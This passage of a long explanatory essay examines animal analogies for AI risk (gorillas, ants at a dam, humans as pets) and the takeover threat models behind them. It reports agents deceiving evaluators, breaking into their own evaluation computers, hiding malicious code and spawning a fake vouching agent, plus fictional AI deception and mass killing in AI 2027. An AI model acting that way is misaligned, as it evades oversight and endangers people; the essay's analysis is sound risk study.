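This result depends on fights being dangerous. If losing a fight took away only 2 points, two hawks would average 1 point each, and an animal would do better as a hawk whatever the other animal did. The doves would then disappear. Stags often back down because a rival could injure them, but a logging company has little to fear from gorillas. Whether a superintelligence would back down may therefore depend on how much harm people could do to it if it tried to take what they needed. If they could do very little, the fact that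 stags avoid fighting isn't much reason to expect a superintelligence to do the same.

The commenter also mentions the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly commits to going straight can force a much cleverer opponent to swerve. In theory, people could use a similar tactic against an AI, for example by setting up an automatic power cut that nobody could cancel. But this would work only if the AI needed the power and couldn't tamper with the mechanism first.

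AI Impacts also objects that more powerful countries arguably control less powerful ones but don't wipe them out, and that most colonised countries eventually became independent. But some colonised peoples, such as the Aboriginal Tasmanians, suffered much worse. Colonised people could also learn their rulers' languages and use their weapons, and the rulers often wanted their labour. Gorillas have none of these advantages, and people living alongside a superintelligence may not either.

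### Whether an AI would compete for our habitat

Many species die out because another species takes over their habitat. *The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in the magazine *Noema*, raises this as a problem for the comparison between humans and animals, since software doesn't need land for food or shelter and so may never compete with us in that way. The objection applies directly to the AI Impacts version of the argument, which explains human dominance by saying that humans usually get their way when they and other animals want the same land.

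But software runs on computers, which need land, electricity and cooling. People can easily spare what data centres use now, but they might not be able to spare what a superintelligence would want if more computing always helped it achieve its goal. This is the argument about resources behind the anthill image. In his first Toronto lecture, Christiano described what would amount to habitat loss for humans. He said that many people might die soon after an AI takeover "if we were unable to maintain a habitable environment", according to the transcript in Christiano (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*.

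Software's lack of a body might still protect us for a while, since people would have to repair the power lines. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises an interview reply in which Christiano argued that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could end up with abilities that left humans very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. This addresses whether such a system could take our habitat, but not why it would.

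The word "species" suggests a group with common interests, but AI systems might not have common interests. Replying to a related argument in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, AI Impacts notes that companies are more competent than individual people but haven't overpowered them, partly because companies compete for customers. AI systems might compete for users in the same way. People might also get some AIs to keep watch on the rest, whereas a gorilla can't hire one group of humans to protect it from another. This would fail if the AIs found it more useful to cooperate with one another than with us.

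### Gorillas did not design humans

The most obvious difference between the two cases is that people are making AI. The gorillas' ancestors didn't choose what humans would want, or stop human evolution at a safe point to check how it was going. AI companies can decide how to train a system and test it before they release it, or decide not to build it.

Christiano takes this difference seriously. He told his audience that conflict with AI would be "a very peculiar thing", because people wrote the code and ran it to do what they wanted. In much of his first lecture, he tries to explain how such a conflict could happen anyway.

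Part of the explanation is that nobody writes an AI's goals into it line by line. According to AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, developers usually start with a random system and repeatedly modify it towards the behaviour they want. They can see the behaviour, but they don't understand the mechanisms that produce it. Christiano helped invent *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. In Field's account of the lectures, Hinton said that a system can produce answers people like without pursuing the goals they intended.

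Testing also offers limited reassurance. Gibbs quotes Christiano as saying that AI systems "can become aware that they are being tested", and already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for. A farmer who breeds only from gentle bulls doesn't have this problem, because bulls don't pretend to be gentle to influence his choice.

So people are better placed than the gorillas' ancestors were, but how much better depends on how well the methods for shaping an AI's goals work. The gorilla comparison would be almost no guide to what to expect if developers could reliably choose those goals, but it is still relevant if they can influence them only roughly. Either way, people still have the option of not building the machine, which the gorillas' ancestors never had.

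### From second place to extinction

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version of the comparison includes the fact that people are building AI. AI Impacts quotes a 2024 piece in which he calls the second species argument the most succinct argument for AI risk. When he has only two sentences to explain the risk, he often says something like "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans." Real chimpanzees didn't invent humans, but in his version they can choose whether to, as people can choose whether to build AI.

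Carlsmith reduces the argument to one premise and a conclusion. The premise is that AIs with general intelligence would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans. The conclusion is "That's scary." He says this is "very far from airtight logic" but that he likes the "intuition pump", a philosopher's term for an example that makes a conclusion seem plausible without proving it.

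The concession is right, because Carlsmith's premise includes nothing about what the second species would do. His conclusion is also modest, since it can be reasonable to be scared of something that will probably turn out fine. People who use the chimpanzees to argue that humanity *will* die out are claiming much more than he does. He made a longer case in a March 2022 talk at Harvard, based on his report about the existential risk from AI that seeks power. That description already includes something about what the AI would do. Researchers have used surveys to test how well the short version persuades people.

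Gorillas and chimpanzees lost control of their future to humans, but both still exist, partly because some people care about them and partly because nobody has yet wanted all of their forest. They are therefore evidence that a less capable species can lose control of its future, but not that it must go extinct.

The argument needs different premises for humans losing control and for humans dying out. For humans to lose control, AI would have to be better than people at the tasks that keep people in charge, and would have to pursue its own goals even when people told it to stop. For humans to die out, the AI would also have to give little or no weight to human survival, and achieving its goals would have to involve using up what people need or removing people as a threat. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, included something like this last condition in a blog post that AI Impacts quotes. He predicted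 conflict if two species "both want the same thing and only one can have it", by which he meant being the dominant species.

AI Impacts defends a premise about goals in a separate argument, about "competent non-aligned agents". In that argument, people build AI systems that pursue goals autonomously, but don't work out how to make those goals compatible with human welfare. The systems are competent enough to gain the power to achieve their goals, so the future goes badly for people. AI Impacts lists the objection that it is unclear whether AI will tend to have goals that are bad for humans. Facts about gorillas don't help answer this objection, because they concern human goals.

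The premise about future value also needs support. The wiki page moves in a single sentence from humans losing control to the future losing most of its value. If the AIs in charge cared about much the same things as people, the future might keep a lot of its value, although someone who values self-government for its own sake would still consider the loss of control terrible.

### "A new artificial species"

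The comparison with a new species appeared in news coverage of AI in September 2026. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused his employer and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, posted a response the same day. According to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, he wrote that the companies can't control even today's AIs, and that if they did succeed, they would have created "a new artificial species of superintelligences" that obeyed "a tiny handful of people".

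Kokotajlo's species is one that obeys its makers. He uses it to describe what would happen if the companies solved the problem of control, and he objects that a few people would then have more power than anyone in history. This is close to Theodore Kaczynski's second case, in which an elite keeps control of the machines and everyone else depends on its kindness. Kokotajlo also fears that AI will rebel, but quoting the phrase as a warning of rebellion reverses its meaning.

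CBS News also reported doubts that such a species is near. Melanie Mitchell said today's systems are "nowhere near" the general capabilities of humans. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thought it would take years, if not decades, for AI to match the full range of human skills.

Christiano used the comparison at the Hinton Lectures, the Toronto series at which Hinton also spoke. He had joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation two months earlier but was speaking for himself. In his first lecture, he defined an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots in the same sense that humans today call the shots" on Earth. He said anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thinks the risk of a takeover within three years is high.

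The Mexican newspaper El Diario de Sonora reported a more direct version. In its article *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026), Christiano ends by saying that humanity has now created a "second species" that is more numerous and more intelligent than we are. The quotation is in Spanish, so his English wording may have been different, and Gibbs's report on the lectures for *Newsweek* doesn't include it. El Diario de Sonora also reports that he compared the chance of a takeover to a coin toss, but in the transcript he says this only of a world that builds AI as quickly and easily as it can, and he hopes the real chance is much lower.

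As printed, the remark is also odd because it describes the more intelligent species as already existing. In the second lecture, Christiano talked about the future. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his view that in four years the world could have billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything. "More numerous and more intelligent" fits that forecast much better than it fits the AI of 2026.

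Christiano told the audience that there is no *reference class*, meaning no set of similar past cases, that would show whether the chance of a takeover is 10% or 50%. This rules out estimating the probability from what happened to gorillas or other species. He expects trouble because of how companies train AI. In Christiano (2026), *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he gives the continued difficulty of alignment as one reason he thinks people could lose control very soon. In the same statement, as reported by Raj in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, Christiano argues that reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results, could give AI agents an incentive to seek power and resources and to hide what they are doing. If people build superintelligence without better alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently,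 and says that most people could die.

He supports this with incidents from 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing hacked the AI company Hugging Face and gained control of the computers that ran their own evaluation. According to the introduction to the published transcript, this followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, but the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over fully. Field reports another case, in which an agent based on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code during a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. Christiano said it "ran into humans as an obstacle". The agent hid the evidence from the person who maintained the code and created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the request.

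These incidents are better evidence about AI goals than anything in the history of apes, because they involve real AI systems. The agents deceived people and broke into computers to complete a task or get a high score. Neither incident shows an agent that wanted to rule over humans or was indifferent to whether they lived. Christiano worries about the same kind of failure in the much more capable systems of 2028.

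## Ants and harm without malice, 2010–2026

An AI with no interest in ruling over people could still kill them by taking something they needed. In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote, in a sentence people still quote, that the AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you", but you are made of atoms that it can use for something else. A draft of the chapter, dated 31 August 2006 and used for a Korean translation (Yudkowsky, 2006), predates the book in which the chapter appeared.

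Yudkowsky imagined an AI with molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom. Such an AI would rearrange the matter of the solar system to suit its goal, rather than use robot armies or blackmail. People would die unless the goal took account of what happened to them.

Many people instead pictured the usual film plots described in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, in which the defence system Skynet becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war, or the spaceship computer HAL turns on its crew to save itself. The article calls fears of an AI takeover a misunderstanding of AI and a distraction from likelier risks. Someone who thinks the danger depends on a machine hating us can also dismiss it by pointing out that software has no feelings. Yudkowsky accepts that the AI has no hatred but denies that this makes us safe.

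Few people think of themselves as a supply of atoms, but most have seen an anthill and can imagine destroying one without being angry at the ants.

### From aliens to a dam

Writers speculating about aliens had already used ants to represent humans. Centauri Dreams' *Looking Out on a Cosmic Aegean* (2009) quotes a writer named Magli, who borrows an image from the Strugatsky brothers, Soviet science-fiction writers, in which ants find the remains of a picnic with no explanation left in ant language. Magli compares the ants to people today trying to understand ancient monuments.

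The physicist Michio Kaku used an anthill to explain why aliens haven't contacted us. Mentat, a user of an online physics forum, remembered Kaku arguing, on tapes of a lecture he thought was from 1989, that nobody who sees an anthill feels compelled to bend down and teach the ants science, and that aliens might feel the same about us. In May 2014 the blogger Tim Urban quoted another version, in which workers are building a ten-lane superhighway next to an anthill and Kaku asks whether the ants could understand what a superhighway is. In both versions the ants lack human knowledge, but humans don't harm them.

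Stephen Hawking's version of the comparison, in which the ants drown, was a reply to a teacher of AI. The teacher was one of the Reddit users who sent Hawking questions in July 2015, and he kept having what he called "The Terminator Conversation" with his classes. He thought the danger lay in complicated code behaving unpredictably in unusual cases. He wrote that software has no motives or "evil morality" and only tries to optimise a function that people gave it. He asked whether Hawking disagreed.

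*Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reprints Hawking's reply to a teacher. Hawking agreed that the media often misrepresent what people say about AI, and wrote that the real risk "isn't malice but competence". He said the teacher was probably not "an evil ant-hater", but that if the teacher ran a hydroelectric project and there was an anthill in the area to be flooded, it would be "too bad for the ants".

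Hawking makes readers the builders of a green energy project that they would probably approve of. They can therefore recognise the attitude of destroying things without hating them as their own, and don't have to imagine a strange mind that has it.

The Independent reported the answer as a warning that computers could become so competent that "they kill us by accident", but "accident" doesn't quite fit the example. The builder can know about the anthill and flood the valley anyway, whereas an accident is something he didn't expect, such as a crack in the dam. If an AI killed people in this way, giving it better information about the consequences wouldn't help, because it would already know them.

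Hawking explained why he expected such a conflict in a separate answer. A biologist had objected that species compete for resources because natural selection favours those that reproduce, and that an AI need not have that drive. Hawking agreed that a designed AI could in principle have any goals, but he expected an extremely intelligent one to gather resources anyway because of instrumental convergence, an idea he credited to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro.

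### The highway

Kaku applied his anthill comparison to AI in a 2016 interview with the television channel CNBC. In his earlier version, the anthill was beside the road. This time he said that people building a ten-lane superhighway who come across an anthill will "just pave over the ants", without hating them.

Kaku offered this comparison in support of the "Terminator" idea, which he called reasonable, that the internet becomes self-aware and decides humans are in the way. Hawking, by contrast, had used ants to steer his questioner away from that film. Kaku also thought it was "way too early to run for the hills", and that the question would become serious by the end of the century.

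Dixon (2016), in *How Likely Is a "Terminator" Future?*, objected to Kaku's reasoning. Kaku had been impressed by AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol that March, because it could learn. Dixon explained that a neural network "learns" by adjusting the strength of its connections until its output fits the pattern its programmers want. He thought it took "a leap of faith" to get from there to computers that pave over humans. He was more worried that people would put systems they couldn't predict in control of things that lives depend on.

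Dixon was right that AlphaGo was poor evidence for Kaku's forecast. But how a system learns doesn't determine what later systems of the same kind will do, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were neural networks too. Dixon also worried about harm without malice, so he was closer to Hawking's teacher than to a sceptic who sees nothing to fear.

Elon Musk's version also involves a road. On a New York Times podcast, the journalist Kara Swisher noted that he used to say AI would treat people like house cats, but had later switched to anthills. Musk replied that AI "does not need to hate us to destroy us". If we were in its way, it would roll over us with no hard feelings, as people do to an anthill when they build a road. He called this "a risk not a prediction", according to the exchange in Tony's blog post *Elon Musk Podcast*. People often trace Musk's road comparison to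 Chris Paine's documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?*. Ducharme (2018) reported his appearance in the film that April, in *Elon Musk Is Railing Against AI Again*.

In *Ilya*, The Guardian's short film about him, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever uses animals in general for his comparison. He says people are fond of animals but don't ask their permission before building a highway. The builders in his comparison therefore have kinder feelings than those in Musk's.

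### Who borrowed from whom

Hawking's dam very probably has the same origin as one Max Tegmark was describing that year. Tegmark, an MIT physicist, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with risks from AI. In Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, from October 2015, he asks his interviewer, David Pogue, whether he would stomp on an ant for kicks. Pogue says no. Tegmark then asks him to imagine being in charge of a hydroelectric plant that will bring green energy to a large region, with an anthill in the flood zone. Tegmark says it's too bad for the ants, but this doesn't make Pogue "an evil ant-killer".

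Two people could easily think of ants independently, but they are much less likely to both add a hydroelectric project, green energy, a flooded anthill and a denial that the person in charge is evil. The resemblance continued in Tegmark's 2017 book, *Life 3.0*, where a sentence about the dam is almost the same as Hawking's. In a video for Big Think, Tegmark also says that people should worry about "not malice but competence", and blames Hollywood for making them worry about the wrong things.

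The two men had plenty of opportunity to share the idea. The Future of Life Institute's *Stephen Hawking in Memoriam* calls Hawking a founding member of its scientific advisory board.

It is harder to say who thought of the dam example. Tegmark probably published it before Hawking's Reddit session began, in *Let's Get Prepared!* (Tegmark, 2015), his answer to a question that the website Edge put to many thinkers for 2015. Hawking's *Science AMA Series*, an archive record of the session, shows that Reddit gathered the questions on 27 July and had his answers by 8 October. But Hawking could have suggested the example to Tegmark in conversation, or they could have worked it out together. In the same set of answers, Hawking credits Omohundro but credits nobody for the ants.

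The evidence about where Musk got his road example is much weaker. According to Scientific American's *Do We Need to Prepare for the Robot Uprising?*, he gave Tegmark's institute $10 million and served with Hawking as a scientific adviser, so he could have heard about the dam there. He also founded OpenAI with Sutskever and others. But his road resembles Kaku's superhighway more than Hawking's dam, and a road through an anthill is obvious enough that several people could have thought of it independently. The artilleryman in H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* had already said that ants get on with their own lives and wars until men want them out of the way.

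### What a detour costs

All these speakers distinguish indifference from malice, and a small calculation shows how much difference it makes to the ants. Suppose that a builder can go round an anthill at an extra cost of *c* dollars, that *N* ants live in it, and that he would pay *w* dollars to keep one ant alive. The whole anthill is then worth *N* × *w* to him, and he goes round it when

*N* × *w* > *c*.

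Malice means *w* is below zero, so he would give something up to see an ant dead. Indifference means *w* is zero, and care means it is above zero.

The table shows what happens to an anthill of 10,000 ants. In the last column the anthill isn't on the route at all, and the builder would have to spend an extra $50 to hit it. (In the formula, *c* is then −50, because avoiding the ants saves him money.)

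| Attitude | *w* per ant | Worth of the anthill | Detour costs $20,000 | Detour costs $50 | Anthill is off the route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malice | −$0.01 | −$100 | Destroyed | Destroyed | Destroyed |
| Indifference | $0 | $0 | Destroyed | Destroyed | Survives |
| Slight care | $0.01 | $100 | Destroyed | Survives | Survives |
| Strong care | $3 | $30,000 | Survives | Survives | Survives |

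An indifferent builder and a malicious one both destroy every anthill on the route, but only the malicious one goes looking for ants that are out of the way. Anyone who has nothing the stronger party wants is therefore fairly safe if that party is indifferent.

The size of the colony matters only if the builder has some feeling about ants. A larger colony gives a caring builder more reason to spare it and a malicious one more reason to destroy it. An indifferent builder gives no weight to any ant, so a million ants matter no more to him than one. Likewise, the existence of billions of people would not by itself make an indifferent AI more careful.

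The row for slight care probably describes Hawking's reader best. Most people would rather not drown an anthill and would move a bucket to avoid one, but they wouldn't cancel a power station to save the ants. Sutskever's builders belong in this row too. A builder would take the $20,000 detour only if each ant were worth more than $2 to them, so ants valued at a cent each would die just as if they were valued at nothing. Showing that an AI cared about people somewhat therefore wouldn't be enough. Its developers would also need to know what it would be giving up by sparing us.

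### The cost of leaving people alone

In a list of claims that Caplan (2016) quotes and answers, Yudkowsky imagines an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It could turn a person's atoms into paperclips, so leaving that person alive has an *opportunity cost*, meaning the value of what the AI could have had instead. Such an AI could use anything, and Yudkowsky expects the opportunity cost never to be zero. The economist Bryan Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

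An AI might still give up very little by sparing people. The bodies of everyone alive make up less than a ten-trillionth of the Earth's mass, so an AI that wanted atoms could get nearly all of them elsewhere. People also need air, farmland and sunlight, so sparing them would mean giving up much more than the atoms in their bodies. But the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, and an AI that could use the whole solar system, as in Yudkowsky's chapter, could leave us the entire planet and lose only a small part of what was available to it.

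In that case even slight care might save us, though indifference would not. A paperclip maximiser that gives people no weight at all would take the Earth for one extra paperclip. A great deal then depends on whether *w* is exactly zero or slightly above it, and we can't learn that from facts about ants. Slight care might also fail before the AI has left the Earth, because leaving the planet alone would then mean giving up nearly everything within its reach.

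The formula also leaves out any use the builder has for living ants. *People vs. ants*, a short blog post, calls it absurd to think that superintelligent beings would take no interest in us, since thousands of biologists would spend much of their time talking to ants if ants could talk. That seems right about the biologists, but they could do their research with a few colonies and wouldn't need the one in the valley. Grace (2023) argues that people don't trade with ants because we can't talk to them, whereas an AI could talk to us.

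If *u* is what the living ants are worth as workers or research subjects, the builder spares them when *N* × *w* + *u* > *c*. Even an indifferent builder then has a reason to go round if the ants' usefulness to him outweighs the trouble of the detour. Samuel Butler expected people to be safe under the machines for a similar reason, and in both cases the protection lasts only while *u* stays high.

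A penalty would work the same way. Some builders avoid the nests of protected species because they would otherwise be fined, whatever they feel about the animals. An AI that gave no weight to people's welfare might also avoid harming them if they could reliably switch it off afterwards. But ants can't penalize builders, and penalties would protect people only while the AI couldn't escape them.

### Why there are still so many ants

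Ants are a strange choice for a warning about extinction, because people have long paved over anthills without coming close to wiping out ants. Ants live on every continent except Antarctica and far outnumber humans. Some species do well in cities, where they nest under the pavement and eat what people drop.

The building site example is evidence that indifferent builders destroy the ant colonies in their way, but not that they destroy the species. If anthills are spread evenly and builders never detour around them, using 1% of the land destroys 1% of the anthills, using half destroys half, and using all of it destroys all of them. The builders' attitude is the same in each case, so a speaker who predicts extinction has to say how much of the Earth the AI would use.

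The usual reply is that a superintelligence might use far more of the Earth than we do. Hawking's answer about resources gives a reason to think so, but how much it would use depends on its goal. A road builder who wants to connect two towns stops once they are connected. An AI with that kind of goal might also stop, and most people might never be in its way. The paperclip maximiser wouldn't stop, because it can always make another paperclip out of whatever is left.

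People are also easier to harm than ants in some respects. A colony can live in a crack in a wall, whereas a city depends on farms, water supplies and power stations that may be hundreds of miles away. An AI could leave most of the land untouched and still kill many people by taking over the parts that feed them. The abundance of ants is a good reason not to treat the destruction of an anthill as a small-scale model of extinction, but it is a weaker reason to expect people to do as well as ants have.

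### Giving the builder a reason to care

Humans make and train AI, whereas ants had no part in making or training the people who build dams. Hawking and Tegmark knew this, and it is why they told the story. Hawking urged the teacher to get his students thinking about how to ensure that AI is beneficial, and Tegmark wanted people to design AI so that we don't end up like the ants. In terms of the calculation, they wanted developers to make *w* high enough that the AI would take the detour.

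Tegmark's other examples show how developers might fail without meaning to. He told Scientific American about a super-AI car whose owner asks it to get to the airport as fast as possible. The owner arrives on time, "chased by helicopters and covered in vomit", because the car gave no weight to anything he hadn't mentioned, including his comfort. King Midas made the same mistake when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and his daughter turned to gold when he hugged her.

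An AI that makes its passenger sick by rushing to the airport, because it misunderstood the request, seems less likely now than in 2015. A language model trained on text about airports can easily infer that passengers would rather not be sick. But the builder in Hawking's example knows that floods kill ants and floods the anthill anyway. Similarly, an AI could know exactly what its passenger wanted and still give it too little weight to slow down.

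## Humans kept as pets or farmed as livestock, 2015–2026

The ants at the dam site die because the builders have no use for them. But people keep pets mainly because they enjoy them, and livestock for meat, eggs, milk or work, so dogs and chickens live in enormous numbers almost everywhere people do. Anyone who predicts that AI will keep humans as pets or livestock is predicting that it will want something from living humans. What it wants would affect which humans it kept, how they lived and when it stopped keeping them.

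### Wozniak's dog and Musk's house cat

In 1970 Marvin Minsky joked about computers keeping people as pets, and by 2007 the idea was familiar enough for a magazine headline. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, reported on a San Francisco meeting where about 600 people discussed that question. They also considered whether the AI would instead turn the whole Earth, including people, into "computronium", or matter arranged for computing.

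Two well-known technology figures took up the idea of humans as pets in March 2015. Elon Musk said we would be like a pet Labrador "if we're lucky" in an interview that StarTalk's *Sunday* (2015) announced for the 22nd. Two days later, news sites were quoting Steve Wozniak, who had told the *Australian Financial Review* that computers would take over from humans, "no question". He wondered whether people might be gods, family pets, or "ants that get stepped on" (Entis, *The Future of AI Is 'Scary and Very Bad for People'*). Wozniak had long dismissed the idea that machines would overtake people within decades, but recent progress had made him reconsider, according to Tegmark's *Wozniak concerned about AI* (2015).

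Wozniak was gloomy about AI in March 2015, though part of his worry was about people losing their jobs rather than being killed. Sophos' *Will artificial intelligence keep humans as pets* (2015) quotes him saying that the machines would "get rid of the slow humans to run companies more efficiently".

By June, Steve Wozniak found the thought of intelligent machines in charge comforting. Snyder's *We're All Going to Be Robots' Pets One Day, and That's OK* reports that he told a conference in Austin, Texas, that the idea had scared him at first. According to ITPro's *Steve Wozniak says humans will become robot pets*, he said that machines smarter than us would "realise they need us", and that we want to be the family pet "and be taken care of all the time". But most owners don't need a dog in the way that Samuel Butler's machines needed mechanics, so the dog depends on their continuing to want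 it.

Wozniak also told the conference that he'd had the idea a few years earlier and had responded by feeding his dog fillet steak and chicken every night, on the principle of doing unto others. Machines would have no obvious reason to return the favour. His example also shows that an owner can treat one animal very kindly while feeding it the meat of others. A superintelligence could likewise be fond of some creatures without being fond of humans.

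Musk's comparison of humans to Labradors was less reassuring than Wozniak's comparison to dogs. In the StarTalk recording, Neil deGrasse Tyson said that Labradors are among the friendliest animals, and suggested that the machines would keep the docile humans, get rid of the violent ones and breed from the rest. People bred Labradors in much the same way. Musk replied that everything would depend on the system's *utility function*, the quantity it tries to maximize. Even a system meant to maximize human happiness, he said, might conclude that it should kill all the unhappy people and inject the others' brains with dopamine and serotonin, two chemicals associated with good moods.

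The following year, Musk said at the Code Conference in California that in the "benign situation" people would be so far below the AI in intelligence that they would be like a pet or a house cat. Trusted Reviews' *Elon Musk's maddest predictions* quotes his next sentence as "I don't love the idea of being a house cat." Unlike Wozniak, Musk didn't want a pet's life, though he thought it was the best that people could expect if they did nothing.

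As a way out, he proposed a "neural lace", a wireless link between brain and computer. The South China Morning Post (2016) reports that he thought surgeons might insert one through the jugular vein instead of opening the skull. The implant is meant to narrow the gap in ability between humans and AI, but it would not change the AI's goals. It would work only if people with implants could keep up with machines that are not limited by the speed of a human brain. Even then, people without implants might be like house cats compared with those who had them.

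### The corgis in *AI 2027*

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how superintelligence might arrive. In the bleaker of its two endings, an American company keeps using a system called Agent-4 even though the company's safety team suspects it of deceiving them. Agent-4 then designs a successor whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4.

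By late 2029 most diseases have cures, poverty has ended, and people have a luxurious basic income and endless new entertainment. Nearly everyone is obsolete and knows it. They also know that they could not resist the machines, but they grow more trusting with each week that passes without an attack. By then a system called Consensus-1 is in charge, acting on behalf of Agent-4 and its Chinese counterpart. In mid-2030 it decides that people are too much in the way of its factories and kills almost all of them with biological weapons.

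The philosopher Bertrand Russell made the same point about trust in 1912, using the example of a chicken. A man feeds the chicken every day of its life, and one day he wrings its neck. The good treatment was real evidence that the man wanted the chicken alive, but not of his reason for wanting it. The people in *AI 2027* make the chicken's mistake, but the AI they trust is also trying to mislead them.

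In *AI 2027*, the pets appear only after the people have died. By 2035, Earth is home to bioengineered creatures that are "to humans what corgis are to wolves". They sit in something like an office all day, looking at reports and excitedly approving of everything. *AI 2027* says this satisfies some of Agent-4's drives, which a note describes as a complicated mess that roughly amounts to doing impressive research, gaining knowledge and resources, and preserving the group of Agent-4 copies.

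An AI that values some quality of humans has a reason to keep that quality and change everything else. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who hopes to live as an AI's pet, as Wozniak expected people would. Agent-4 seems to like having its work approved of. People used to provide that approval, but they also criticise the work, ask awkward questions and take up land, while a creature designed for the purpose approves every time. Humans did something similar with wolves, breeding them for the abilities they liked and against the rest, until some of the descendants had short legs and could not hunt elk. For people to be safe as they are, an AI would need to value the particular people who are alive and what they want for their own lives.

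*AI 2027* is fiction, and its writers say they explored many other versions and aren't particularly attached to this one. Nobody knows whether training would make a superintelligence want approval. But the idea isn't far-fetched, because companies train models on people's ratings of their answers. Such training could produce a system that wants something close to human approval without caring much about who approves or why.

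The robots in the story also scan their victims' brains and store the copies for study or revival. *AI 2027* says in a deadpan note that arguably only a few people actually died. That depends on whether a stored copy would be the same person and whether Agent-4 ever has a reason to run it.

### Whether a comfortable kept life would be a good one

Wozniak thought it would be fine for a kind keeper to have people as pets. The headline of Motherboard's *Elon Musk on superintelligent robots* refers to robots that "enslave us as pets", though Musk hadn't used the word "enslave" when he compared humans to a pet Labrador. The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks "enslave" is the right word even if the keeper is kind.

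Sparrow relies on the work of Philip Pettit, who revived an old theory of freedom called *republicanism* (unrelated to the American party). On this theory, people are unfree if someone *dominates* them, meaning that he can interfere in their choices whenever he likes without having to take account of their interests as they see them, even if he never interferes. A dog with the run of the house is dominated because its freedom depends on the goodwill of its owner, who could shut the door even if he is too fond of the dog ever to do so.

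Many people have a different idea of freedom, in which you are free as long as nobody actually interferes with you. By that standard, the dog is free until someone shuts it in, and humans under an easygoing superintelligence might be freer than they are now. Sparrow thinks this idea explains why far more researchers worry about making AI friendly than about the power it would have. He also suspects it suits the rich people and companies that fund the research, because they have great power over others themselves.

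Citizens of a democracy aren't their government's pets, despite its enormous power, because they can contest what it does and, as a last resort, overthrow it. Sparrow points out that writers on superintelligence generally assume people could not overthrow one. If they are right, then even if a friendly AI asked people what they wanted and did it, our only protection would be that it didn't want to hurt us. Sparrow would be satisfied only by an AI that *could not* act against human interests, and he doubts that anyone could build one. If somebody did, and permanently fixed its idea of our interests, that idea might be wrong.

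Sparrow also expects that being kept as pets would affect how humans behave. People pass Pettit's "eyeball test" if they can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. Dogs and cats work to please the people who feed them, and Sparrow thinks humans would do the same for an AI that could turn against them, and would find it hard to make long-term plans while worrying about how it might react.

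Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, defends life under a friendly superintelligence against this argument. He first explains why the disagreement matters, using an analogy to air travel. People board planes despite the risk of a fatal crash because they usually arrive safely. If the best possible outcome were a hijacking that everyone survived after a few traumatic days, nobody would board, whatever the chance of a crash. Similarly, if being pets is the best possible outcome of superintelligence and is still bad, people can reject superintelligence without estimating any probabilities, as long as the alternatives aren't worse.

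Luck then replaces the AI with God. An all-powerful and perfectly good God could also interfere in our lives whenever He chose, and we could never remove Him or meet Him as equals, so He would dominate us by every test Sparrow uses. If we shouldn't want a friendly AI to exist because it would dominate us, we shouldn't want God to exist either. Luck expects many readers to reject that conclusion, and those who do must also reject the argument against the AI.

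Luck thinks the error is assuming that we should want as much freedom as possible. He imagines humans who have grown decadent under an AI's care and decide to destroy every alien civilisation that might one day threaten their luxury. An AI that can never act against human interests lets them do it, but one that can act against those interests stops them. Luck prefers the second future, although the humans in it are dominated. His other example is parents, who have great unchecked power over young children. Taking that power away completely would deprive the children of the care and closeness they need.

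Someone who has no wish for God to exist can accept the conclusion about God and keep the argument against AI. The comparison with parents is also limited, because parents are supposed to prepare their children to manage without them. Luck grants that adults aren't vulnerable as children are, and uses the example only to show that domination is sometimes acceptable.

Luck's story about the aliens is persuasive, because it would be good if something could stop people who were about to commit an enormous crime. But the AI he describes is nothing like a pet owner. It would give people as much freedom as it could and step in only when that was right, whereas dog owners routinely decide when the dog eats, where it sleeps and whether it has puppies. So Luck makes a good case that people could reasonably accept a powerful guardian, but he doesn't make a case for the pet's life that Wozniak was looking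 forward to. Luck also says that he isn't particularly confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of guardian.

Wozniak, Sparrow and Luck disagree about whether power over people harms them if nobody uses it against them. Wozniak thinks it doesn't, since a dog that eats steak every night has nothing to complain about. Sparrow thinks the power itself is already most of the harm, and Luck thinks it is a real harm that may be worth accepting. Sparrow insists that people see becoming an AI's pets as a threat rather than a promise, but he allows that there might be circumstances in which they should agree to it, which leaves a little room for Luck's view.

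Musk's story about dopamine is a problem for anyone who cares only about comfort. The people in it feel wonderful and face no pain or danger. If their lives still seem terrible, a good life requires more than feeling well looked after, and anyone who defends being kept by an AI has to say what the AI would leave us free to do.

### Harari's farm animals and Hinton's chicken

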